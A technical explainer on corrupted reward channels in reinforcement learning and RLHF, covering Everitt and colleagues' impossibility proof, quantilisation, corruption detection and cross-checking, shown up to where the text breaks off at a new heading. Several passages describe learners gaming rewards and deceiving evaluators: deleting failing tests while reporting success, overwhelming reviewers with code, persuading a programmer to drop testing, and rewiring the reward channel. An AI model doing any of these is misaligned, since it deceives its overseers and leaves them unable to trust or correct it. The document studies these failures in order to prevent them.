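# Corrupted reward channels and the manipulation of human evaluators by more capable learners

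## Rewards, evaluators and where the signal can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a method of machine learning in which a system, the learner, acts, receives a number called the reward for how well it did, and changes its behaviour to receive higher rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chat assistants. The reward is the learner's only information about what its designers want, and it reaches the learner through sensors, software and, very often, human judgement. Everything between what happened and the reward is called the reward channel. When the channel goes wrong in a consistent direction, the learner gets better at something nobody asked for. When a person's judgement is part of the channel, the learner's own behaviour can mislead that person.

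### How a system learns from reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) includes the example of a robot that keeps a house clean. At any moment the robot is in some state, such as in the kitchen with half a battery and crumbs on the floor. It picks an action, such as moving, vacuuming or going back to its dock, and the world passes into a new state, partly by chance. The new state comes with a reward, which Everitt and colleagues put between 0 and 1. The robot's rule for picking actions is its policy. A policy can be a table with one line for each state. In a language model, the policy is the whole network, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

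This kind of problem is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible rewards, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The learner's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(sₜ). Because the goal is to maximize the total, a good policy will sometimes give up reward now for more later, as when the robot stops cleaning to recharge.

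The learner usually starts out knowing neither T nor R and must learn about them by acting. Q-learning, a classic procedure, estimates how much reward will follow each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for that pair a little way towards the sum of the reward received and its best estimate for the new state. Everitt and colleagues note that in simple settings this procedure converges on the policy that collects the most reward. That guarantee covers the reward but not whether the house is clean, which is hard to measure.

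### Learning from human judgements

Nobody can write down R for tasks such as summarizing a news article or giving medical advice. Developers of language models therefore get it from people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

Developers begin by collecting judgements. The model writes two answers to the same question, and an evaluator picks the better one. The evaluator may be a paid rater, an ordinary user or another model. Comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one.

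The developers then fit a reward model, a second network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score r. The standard assumption is that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the evaluators' choices as closely as possible. The reward model receives the same data point whether an evaluator chose an answer because it was better argued or merely because its layout was tidier.

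In the last step, the learner writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. The reward model was trained only on the kind of text the starting model writes, so its scores for very different text are close to guesses. A learner under enough pressure could find text that scores highly but has little merit, and the penalty is meant to make this less likely.

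### True and observed reward

The true reward is how good an outcome is by the designers' intended standard, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives. Everitt and colleagues separate them formally by adding to the MDP a function that turns true reward into observed reward. They illustrate the difference with examples of a boat-racing agent and a household robot in a shower.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The learner found an isolated lagoon where it could circle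 and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to return just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, although its true reward was zero if judged by the aim of the race.

DeepMind (2020) explains the result as reward shaping gone wrong. Shaping means giving a learner some reward on the way to a goal, because it reaches the goal too rarely to learn from that alone. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra rewards are "potential-based". Roughly, each state has a fixed number, and the bonus for a move is the number at the end minus the number at the start. A boat that goes in a circle returns to the number it started with, so its bonuses add up to zero. But the boat collects the points for targets again on every lap. (In OpenAI's account the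 points were the game's own score rather than rewards added as hints, but the effect is the same.) The circling boat had learned a better policy, for the reward it received, than finishing the race.

In one thought experiment, designers reward a robot for keeping a house clean. The robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, or overflows a memory buffer, and gives it the maximum reward. It keeps receiving that reward for as long as it stands under the water, whether or not the house is clean.

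Everitt and colleagues treat both the boat race and the shower as reward corruption, because in each case the learner receives a high number for a state that is worth little by the designers' standard. The faults are still quite different, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to repair the system. In the boat race every instrument worked but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing, whereas in the shower the instrument broke even though they had rewarded the right thing.

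### Why a consistent error is worse than noise

Most reinforcement learning methods cope with a noisy reward. Suppose the true reward is 0.7 for a clean kitchen and 0.3 for standing in the shower, and the sensor is off by up to 0.3 in either direction at random. The robot may rank the two wrongly after one visit to each, but after a thousand visits its averages will be within about a hundredth of the true values and the ranking will be right. If instead the sensor is perfect everywhere except in the shower, where it always reads 1, the average there after a thousand visits is still 1. The observed reward is now a biased estimate of the true one, so averaging cannot correct it, and more experience only makes the robot more confident in the wrong value.

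The learner makes matters worse by seeking out high reward. An error that inflates the reward of a state draws the learner towards that state, while an error that deflates a reward only makes it miss one good option. An ordinary auditor would rate a sensor excellent if it were right in 999 states out of a thousand, but the learner may still end up spending all its time in the remaining one. The errors are not small, either. Everitt and colleagues consider assuming that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small amount, but set this aside because all their examples violate it.

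RLHF is vulnerable to the same problem. One rater's mistake on a single comparison is noise that averages out over thousands of others. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that most raters share, such as one for a confident tone, so the reward model learns it. The reward model then makes the same error each time it scores the same answer.

### Influence, deception and overload

In the shower example, the learner accidentally finds a fault that was already there. A human evaluator is different because the learner's actions can change how well she judges. Everitt and colleagues include a supervisor who is "deceived or inappropriately influenced" among the sources of corruption, and overload can be added to these two. All three could happen to a programmer who reviews a learner's code and whose approval is the learner's reward.

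The learner may influence what the evaluator wants or is willing to approve. Suppose it explains its choices as it works, and over some weeks it persuades her that tests are a waste of time. She now sincerely approves untested code because her standard has moved away from the designers', and she need not be mistaken about the code itself. Such influence is hard to classify because people also change their minds for good reasons, and a learner that taught her something true about testing would have influenced her too. Whether the change counts as corruption depends on whether the designers' intended standard would endorse it, and designers have seldom specified that standard in enough detail to settle the question.

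Deception leaves the evaluator with the right standard but a false picture of what happened. For example, the learner deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass.

A learner can overload an evaluator without changing her standards or telling her anything false. Suppose it submits 4,000 lines where 200 would have done, and she has 15 minutes to review them. It hides nothing, but she has time to read only some of the lines. She finds nothing wrong in those and approves the rest on trust.

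### Why no intent is needed

*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), offers a definition of deception that is meant to avoid the suggestion of a plan in words like "deceive". It calls a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's and acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. Including the sender's belief is a little inconsistent with the survey's aim of setting mental states aside, and elsewhere it refers simply to false beliefs in the receiver. The simpler version is enough for a learner in training, where deception means that the evaluator believes something false and the learner's reward is higher as a result.

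Selection alone can make a learner mislead its evaluator more often, even if the learner never represents her beliefs or aims to change them. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of every 100 answers a learner gives to hard questions, 60 are right, 20 are wrong in a way the evaluator notices, and 20 are wrong but convincing. She approves 80. Training makes the approved kinds of answer more common and the rejected kind rarer, until the rejected kind is gone and the others remain in their old proportions. Approval has then risen from 80 to 100 percent and accuracy from 60 to 75 percent, but the share of answers that are wrong and convincing has also risen, from 20 to 25 percent, and the evaluator cannot see any of the remaining errors. Her approval no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. If she likes the convincing wrong answers even slightly better, perhaps because correct answers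 to hard questions tend to come with hedges, further training will favour them.

The same arithmetic applies to overload, with "wrong but too long to check" in place of "wrong but convincing". Influence also requires that the learner's reward include judgements the evaluator makes after she has changed. A learner rewarded over a long conversation can get credit for shifting her opinions, while one rewarded separately for each answer gets no credit for a shift that only raises later ratings.

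Chen and colleagues list flawed rewards among several features of training that can give rise to deceptive tendencies. They also write that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. Selection does not support so strong a claim, because training favours misleading behaviour only if it occurs during training and evaluators reward it, on balance, more than the honest alternative.

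### The capability gap

How much an evaluator misses depends largely on the capability gap, or how far the learner's ability at a task exceeds the evaluator's ability to judge the result. One rough way to gauge this gap is to compare the work current models can do with the time people have to check it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has more than a hundred software tasks and has timed skilled professionals on most of them. For each model, it fits a curve relating the human expert's time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned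 in the same update that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the figure gives little indication of how far above 16 hours the model's horizon might be.

A rater usually has minutes. In section 6's experiment with time-limited evaluators, people had three to ten minutes. Sixteen hours is 96 times the upper limit.

That ratio does not measure the gap directly, because checking work is often much quicker than doing it. The 16-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works unattended, and METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But a 50% horizon also means that about half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail, and a person or a program has to identify the failures. Software can do most of this on METR's own tasks, which have clear scoring criteria. Even so, METR searches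 the runs for cases where a model gained the score without properly doing the task, and several human reviewers check the ones it flags.

The figure from May is already out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, and results on less tidy work are lower. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by October its agents completed 46 percent of its research tasks of two to four hours and 35 percent of those of four to eight hours.

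The models did worst where METR asked for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For a learner trained on this kind of work, the gap may be much narrower than 16 hours against ten minutes suggests, but there is also no program to check the work, so the reward has to come from somebody's opinion.

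## The proof that a reward signal cannot reveal its own corruption

Everitt and colleagues prove that no learner, however clever, can reliably identify and discount corrupted rewards from its rewards alone. For example, a robot might receive the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, and it could not reliably work out from its rewards that this one is false. The proof pairs every environment with another in which good and bad states are swapped but the learner observes exactly the same things. A learner that does well in one environment therefore does badly in the other, so it needs outside knowledge of how the reward channel can fail.

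### Adding corruption to a decision process

Everitt and colleagues define a corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) as a tuple ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩. The first four parts are the states, actions, possible rewards and transition function of an ordinary MDP, with finite sets and rewards between 0 and 1. The other two are a true reward function Ṙ and a corruption function C. The corruption function takes a state and its true reward and returns the observed reward:

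R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

The dot marks the true reward and the hat marks the observed one. Where the reward channel works, Cₛ returns the true reward unchanged. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The corruption function can therefore differ between states, but it is fixed within each state.

The learner does not know which CRMDP it is in. At most, it knows a class ℳ of possible CRMDPs, each with its own transitions, true rewards and corruption. Its policy can use the whole history of states, actions and observed rewards to pick the next action. This includes policies that run experiments, test rewards for anomalies or distrust rewards that look too good.

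Regret measures how well a policy does. Write G(μ, π) for the total true reward that policy π can expect over t steps in environment μ. The regret of π is the gap between this total and the best total available to a policy that knows μ from the start:

Reg(μ, π) = max over π′ of G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π)

If the best policy would earn 90 over 100 steps and the learner earns 60, the learner's regret is 30, or 0.3 per step. The worst-case regret over a class, Reg(ℳ, π), is the largest regret π has in any member of the class.

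### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then every policy π, from any starting state and over any number of steps, satisfies

Reg(ℳ, π) ≥ ½ × max over π′ of Reg(ℳ, π′)

The worst policy, such as one designed to seek out bad states, reaches the maximum on the right. Even the best policy has a worst case at least half as bad. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, by analogy with earlier results about search methods.

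Every environment μ in the class has a mirror image μ⁻. A state with true reward r in μ has true reward 1 − r in μ⁻. The mirror corruption function undoes this change and then applies the original corruption, so C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x). The class contains μ⁻ because it contains all true reward functions and all corruption functions.

The learner observes the same reward in each state of both environments, since

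C⁻ₛ(1 − Ṙ(s)) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

The transitions are also the same. Any policy therefore meets the same histories with the same probabilities and behaves identically in μ and μ⁻. At every step its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1, and over t steps

G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t

Now let best(μ) and worst(μ) be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can reach in μ. A policy that collects as little as possible in μ collects as much as possible in μ⁻, so best(μ⁻) = t − worst(μ). Adding the regrets of π in the two environments gives

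[best(μ) − G(μ, π)] + [t − worst(μ) − G(μ⁻, π)] = best(μ) − worst(μ)

The right-hand side no longer depends on the policy, so lowering regret in one environment raises it by the same amount in the mirror image. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half the sum or more. Choosing μ as the environment with the widest gap between best and worst completes the proof, because that gap is the largest regret any policy can have.

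The smallest example has two states, and the learner chooses between them at every step. It observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. In the accurate world these are the true rewards. In the mirror world the true rewards are 1 and 0, and the channel reports the opposite. A policy that chooses the second state with probability p has a regret per step of 1 − p in the accurate world and p in the mirror world. A learner that trusts its rewards (p = 1) therefore has no regret in the accurate world and the maximum in the mirror world. Choosing p = ½ minimizes the worst-case regret, which is then ½ in each world. More steps do not help the learner tell the worlds apart, because each state gives the same observed reward in both.

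### One extra fact that would settle the matter

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turned this mirror pair into a game for language models. One of two options pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each choice. The reports are accurate for four rounds. After that, the payouts may swap, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both, or neither. If the reports flip, the history is the same whether only the payouts swapped or only the scorekeeper became dishonest.

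Nik Khah then added one verified record, which showed the real result of a single round beside the scorekeeper's report of it. That record is enough to identify the scorekeeper as honest or dishonest, but only because, under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts reversing results does so in every later round. Without that rule, checking the report for round 5 would not show whether the report for round 6 was accurate.

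The models used the record unevenly. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, identified every dishonest scorekeeper, but it also called an honest one dishonest 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed and 58 percent of the time when the payouts had swapped. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B made the same mistakes 26 and 48 percent of the time. Under a strict reading of the rules Nik Khah set before the runs, only the 38 percent figure stands without qualification. These models are old and had to answer with a single letter, so current models that can reason in writing first may do much better. Even in cases where the Qwen models had correctly called the scorekeeper dishonest, they took its reports at face value more than 80 percent of the time when a separate question asked which of two new options paid. This result is harder to attribute to misreading the record.

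### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns the worst case over unrestricted corruption, not what usually happens. An engineer who has tested the sensors may have good reason to give the mirror world a probability of only 1 percent. If the learner then always chooses the second state, its expected regret is 0.01 per step. But the 1 percent comes from her knowledge of the hardware, and even a million steps of reward data would not change it, because both worlds produce the same observations.

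Everitt and colleagues draw a similar lesson for the robot. It might stay out of the shower and bake cakes instead, but the rewards it observes are also consistent with the cake reward being corrupt and the shower reward being correct. They do not find this surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They prove the theorem to make designers state what connection they are assuming.

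The paper claims that without some such assumption "no agent can outperform a random agent", which is stronger than what the theorem proves. In the world where rewards are accurate, a learner that trusts them outperforms one that chooses between the two states at random. The claim can be wrong even about worst-case performance. Suppose the learner has ten actions, one leading to the first state and nine to the second. Choosing actions at random puts it in the second state 90 percent of the time, with a worst-case regret of 0.9 per step. A policy that half the time takes the one action leading to the first state has a worst-case regret of 0.5.

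### Assumptions that break the mirror

An assumption helps if it excludes the mirror image of the learner's actual environment. Assuming that random error is mild enough does this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses training in which a program scores groups of answers and, with probability p, reverses all its verdicts on a group. The expected update is then the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p. If reversals happen 20 percent of the time, the expected update shrinks to 60 percent of its size but still points the right way. At 50 percent it vanishes, and at 100 percent it points exactly backwards, as it would in the mirror environment. Assuming that p is below one half therefore excludes that environment. The paper notes that this is a property of its particular corruption rule, not of faulty verifiers in general.

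Another approach is to limit the total corruption over time, as in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022). This suits a brief attack or an occasional glitch, but not the shower, where the error recurs at every step and the total exceeds any fixed limit if the robot stays long enough.

Everitt and colleagues instead limit the number of states in which the channel can fail. They divide the states into safe ones, where the observed reward is certain to be the true one, and risky ones, of which at most q are corrupt. A safe state might be the laboratory that built the robot, where engineers have checked every sensor. They do not limit the size of the error in a corrupt state, and the learner is not told which states are corrupt.

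Everitt and colleagues also make the environment easy. The learner can get from any state to any other and can stay in any of them, and good states are plentiful. For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states has a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that few real tasks allow the learner to stay put. They include these conditions partly to strengthen their next negative result, by showing that the learner can fail even in a favourable environment.

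### Two learners that still fail

That result, Theorem 16, concerns two idealized learners. One maximizes observed reward, in the manner of Q-learning. The other treats observed reward only as evidence. It starts with a probability for each environment in the class, updates these as it explores and then maximizes expected true reward. It has no interest in a high reading for its own sake, and one might expect it to avoid the shower. Everitt and colleagues show that for any number of risky states there is a class, meeting all the assumptions above, in which both learners have a long-run regret per step of

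1 − 1/(number of risky states)

Suppose ten risky states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of them are corrupt. A learner that maximizes observed reward settles in the state with an observed reward of 1.0. But corruption may have swapped the rewards of the highest and lowest states, so that the chosen state's true reward is 0.1. This environment belongs to the class because only two states are corrupt and the number of good states is unchanged. The learner earns 0.1 at each step when it could have earned 1.0, so its regret is 0.9. With a thousand states and evenly spaced rewards, its regret would be 0.999.

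The learner that treats reward as evidence may start out believing that perfect readings are usually faults, and so prefer the state that reads 0.8. But the class also contains an environment with the same ten readings in which that state is worth 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 is worth 1.0. The learner has no evidence about the channel that could rule this environment out, so treating reward as evidence is of limited use. Once it has visited every state, it has nothing more to learn, so it goes to the state it prefers and stays there. It avoids this only if its starting beliefs are so even that it never comes to prefer any state, and almost no set of starting beliefs is that even.

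### Choosing at random among good states

Both learners fail because each commits to a single state, and in the worst case that state's reward is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues therefore turn to quantilisation, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed for systems whose objective leaves out something their operators care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that aims to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

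In the simplest version, the learner explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there. If there are few corrupt states and many good ones, it will probably pick a good one.

The regret bound follows from counting. By the assumption that good states are plentiful, at least a share 1 − δ of all states makes the list. At most q of those are corrupt, and at worst they are worth nothing. The rest are worth at least δ. With |S| states in total, the expected true reward per step is at least

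δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

A high threshold admits only excellent states but makes the list short, so that a corrupt state on it has a better chance of selection. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which guarantees a long-run regret per step of at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

With one corrupt state in a thousand, the best threshold is about 0.97. Roughly 32 states are on the list, the learner has a 3 percent chance of picking the corrupt one, and its regret is at most about 0.06. This bound rises to 0.19 when 1 percent of states are corrupt and to 0.53 when 10 percent are.

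Randomness improves the guarantee because a learner that maximizes reward is drawn to any fault that inflates it, while a random choice from a long list doesn't single out the fault. It would achieve nothing if faults turned up in random places. The form of randomness also matters. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many lead to a corrupt one. A learner that picks actions at random some of the time still spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser picks between the two states with equal probability.

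Everitt and colleagues also define a version of the quantiliser for tasks in which the learner has to keep moving. It chooses among policies that draw their rewards from different states, so that one inflated state cannot support them all. It must first estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. Its guarantee can also be weak, because a learner that spends much of its time travelling between good states earns little per step. They are more hopeful about the boat race, where circling scored only about 20 percent more than racing properly, so a quantiliser set to allow scores that much lower could probably choose among many ways of winning.

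### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantiliser on a small grid, apparently of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantiliser with Q-learning that took a random action 10 percent of the time, and with softmax Q-learning, which is more likely to choose actions with higher estimated value. Each learner had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step, with the standard deviation across runs for the quantilisers.

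| Learner | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

With four goal tiles, Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.924, but its true reward averaged 0.009. It found the corrupt tile in every run and stayed there apart from its random moves. The quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 observed almost the same average reward, 0.915, but its true reward averaged 0.765. Its large standard deviation is consistent with most runs ending on a goal tile and the rest on the corrupt one. If so, someone with a single robot would get one of those two outcomes rather than the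 average.

With only one goal tile, the same quantiliser earned 0.049. Some drop is unavoidable, because half the tiles on its list of good ones are now corrupt. But choosing with equal odds between a tile worth 0.9 and a tile worth 0 should earn about 0.45, and the threshold should make no difference, since no empty tile reaches 0.2. Everitt and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, so it's unclear how far the one-goal results test the method. The regret bound does not apply here, because it assumes that good states are plentiful, and most tiles in this grid are worth 0.1.

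### Quantilisation in larger tasks

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method in three simulated games, using human demonstrations in place of a list of states. The learner ranks the demonstrations by a flawed reward and imitates only those that score highest. If it imitates the top 10 percent, it takes any action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did, which limits how often it can do something they seldom did. Carey proves that this gives the best available guarantee when the flawed reward can overstate an action's true worth without limit but understate it only by a bounded amount. If the reward can understate an action's worth without limit, plain imitation or plain maximization has the better guarantee.

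Quantilisers beat reward maximizers in all three games. In one of them, a maximizer rewarded for leaning forward fell over instead of walking. Quantilisation was clearly better than plain imitation only in that game, at its strictest setting, and was somewhat worse in the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines overstates these results.

Similar ideas now appear in work on language models. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Raising n makes it more likely that the chosen answer owes its high score to an error in the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where true reward rises at first as the selection gets stricter and then falls. One of its remedies is to draw n at random. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds randomness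 to the selection itself. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the average error in favour of the chosen answer grows without limit as n grows under plain best-of-n, but levels off when the selection is random enough. As with the quantiliser, the developer gives up some observed reward to limit this error.

### Corruption that sticks out

A learner can do better still if corrupt rewards look different from genuine ones. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true reward changes gradually. The designers supply a measure of distance between states, and the true rewards of two states can differ by no more than the distance between them. Corruption is "spiky" if it breaks this rule more badly than the genuine rewards appear to.

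The algorithm by Mancuso and colleagues scores each state by how badly it conflicts with the others. Starting with the worst, it marks states as corrupt and removes them from the comparison until it reaches one that conflicts with none of those left. They prove that, under their assumptions, this marks every corrupt state and no others. The learner then replaces each corrupt reward with the lowest value consistent with the uncorrupted states around it.

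On one grid, a corner tile reads 11 while its neighbours read 6 and 7. Neighbouring tiles are one unit apart, so their true rewards can differ by at most 1, and the 11 must be wrong. The neighbour's reading of 7 implies that the corner is worth at least 6, which is its true reward. A standard learner that trusted the readings earned a true total of 48, when the best possible was 64. With the algorithm, it reached 64 after 57,000 episodes of training, compared with about 31,000 for a learner with access to the true rewards. The method also succeeded on a second grid where the best route ran through corrupt tiles, a case that the proof of optimality did not cover.

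The two grids have only 25 tiles each, and the designers had to provide the right distance measure in advance. Many errors in human judgement would also escape detection because they are not spiky. For example, a shared preference for a confident tone inflates the scores of similar answers by similar amounts, so no single score stands out.

### When the learner can change the corruption

All these results assume that the corruption function is fixed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this in their open questions, asking what happens if the learner's actions can influence how its reward is corrupted. The assumption fits a faulty shower sensor reasonably well, but it often fails for a human evaluator because the learner can change the evaluator's standards, for example by persuading a programmer to approve untested code.

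The corruption function can stay fixed if the state includes the evaluator's beliefs. For example, a flawed program paired with a vigilant programmer is one state, with a low observed reward, and the same program paired with a persuaded programmer is another, with a high one. The no-free-lunch theorem still applies, but the assumptions behind the more hopeful results become much harder to defend.

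The number of corrupt states grows. With 1,000 possible programs, half of them flawed, and a programmer who is either vigilant or persuaded, there are 2,000 states, and in 500 of them she approves a flawed program. With a quarter of all states corrupt, the quantiliser's bound on regret rises to 0.75 even if every other assumption holds. The other assumptions are also doubtful. The quantiliser begins by visiting every state, so it would have to mislead the programmer to finish exploring. It also needs to be able to return from any state to any other, but she may stay persuaded.

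Safe states also become harder to guarantee. Engineers can check every sensor in the laboratory, but an evaluator who comes there to judge the learner brings her beliefs with her. A learner in a CRMDP always knows which state it is in, but nobody can observe an evaluator's beliefs directly. Everitt and colleagues also leave open the case of a hidden state.

A learner that can alter the channel may also have a reason to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves this for an extreme case. If rewiring the channel guarantees that every later reward exceeds any genuine one, the policy with the highest total reward rewires the channel whenever it can. Persuading an evaluator may take longer and yield less reward, but it can still increase the total. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.8 per task, but the learner could earn nothing for five tasks while it persuades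 the programmer, then earn 1.0 on every task after that. It gives up 4 points and then gains 0.2 per task, so it breaks even at 25 tasks in all. Persuasion would therefore lower the total for a learner trained on its total over 10 tasks, but raise it for one trained on its total over 100.

Designers can try to remove the learner's incentive to tamper with its reward process. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes later work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, who used causal influence diagrams, or graphs showing which variables affect others, to find when that incentive arises. One design that removes it is current-reward optimization, in which the learner scores possible futures by the reward function it has now, even if it would change that function later. If the programmer's present standards supply the function, the learner gains nothing by persuading her to change them, because its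 plan gets credit only for code she would approve today, including code she would approve by mistake.

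## When cross-checking several sources recovers the true reward

After their no-free-lunch theorem, Everitt and colleagues describe a way to avoid the limit it sets. The robot might discover that its shower reading is false if it also received a report about the shower while in the kitchen. If the learner can collect reports about every state from enough different places, and the channel is faulty in only a few of them, a majority vote gives the true reward. This works well for broken sensors but is much less reliable for human evaluators, who can all be wrong about the same thing.

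### Why ordinary reinforcement learning cannot cross-check

In an ordinary CRMDP, the learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot can read the shower's reward only in the shower, where its sensor is short-circuited, so no reading from another room can contradict the faulty ones.

The method of Mancuso and colleagues compares states using the designers' distance measure. Without some such rule, a learner cannot infer anything about the reward in one state from the reward in another.

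### Decoupled feedback

Everitt and colleagues therefore change what the learner observes. In place of a single observed reward function, they give each state s its own function R̂ₛ. When the learner is in s, it receives a pair

⟨s′, R̂ₛ(s′)⟩

Here s′ is a state drawn at random, possibly the learner's own, and R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward the channel in s reports for it. If the learner can find out nothing about s′ from s, the second entry is a blank, #. Corruption is any mismatch between R̂ₛ(s′) and the true reward Ṙ(s′). Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every entry is blank except the one for the learner's own state. The same idea works for actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the learner gets feedback on actions other than the one it takes.

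The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the learner is told that at most one of them is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the learner observes rewards for both states from each state, and both times they are 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂. With ordinary feedback, it observes only the current state's reward, which is 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. Each of the four possible combinations of true rewards determines which states, if any, must be corrupt.

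| True rewards of s₁ and s₂ | Corrupt states required, decoupled feedback | Corrupt states required, ordinary feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | both | s₂ |
| 0 and 1 | none | none |
| 1 and 0 | both | both |
| 1 and 1 | both | s₁ |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the learner can rule out every possibility in which both are. This leaves one possibility with decoupled feedback and three with ordinary feedback.

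The learner was a little lucky here that the two reports agreed. If it had heard in s₂ that both states were worth 1, it would know that one of its sources was corrupt but not which, and the true reward of s₁ could be 0 or 1. It would need a third source to determine which.

### When the majority must be right

Theorem 19 states how many sources are enough. It assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, that the channel in every safe state is accurate about all the states it covers, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. For every state s′, one of two conditions must also hold:

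- the learner can observe the reward of s′ from at least one state that it knows to be safe; or
- the learner can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

There is then a policy that learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps.

A report from a safe state is accurate by assumption, so one is enough. Nik Khah's verified record served the same purpose in the scorekeeper game. Without a safe state, suppose the learner has 2q + 1 reports about s′ from different states. At most q of them are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and give the same number. They outnumber the wrong reports even if the wrong ones all agree. With only 2q reports, half could give the right number and half the same wrong one. The reports must come from different states because a thousand readings from the same corrupt state are still one source.

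Everitt and colleagues mention that somewhat weaker conditions would be enough if the learner identified corrupt states as it went and then ignored them. Suppose at most two states are corrupt and the learner has five reports about the kitchen, of which three agree and two differ. The two that differ must come from corrupt states, so no other state is corrupt and the learner can trust the rest. A single report from any of them is then enough to establish the reward of a room that the learner could not otherwise have checked.

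All this requires the learner to know where it is when it receives a report. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the signal about its location can be corrupt. The majority vote could then fail, because one faulty room that the robot mistook for five rooms would have five votes.

### How long the learner may need

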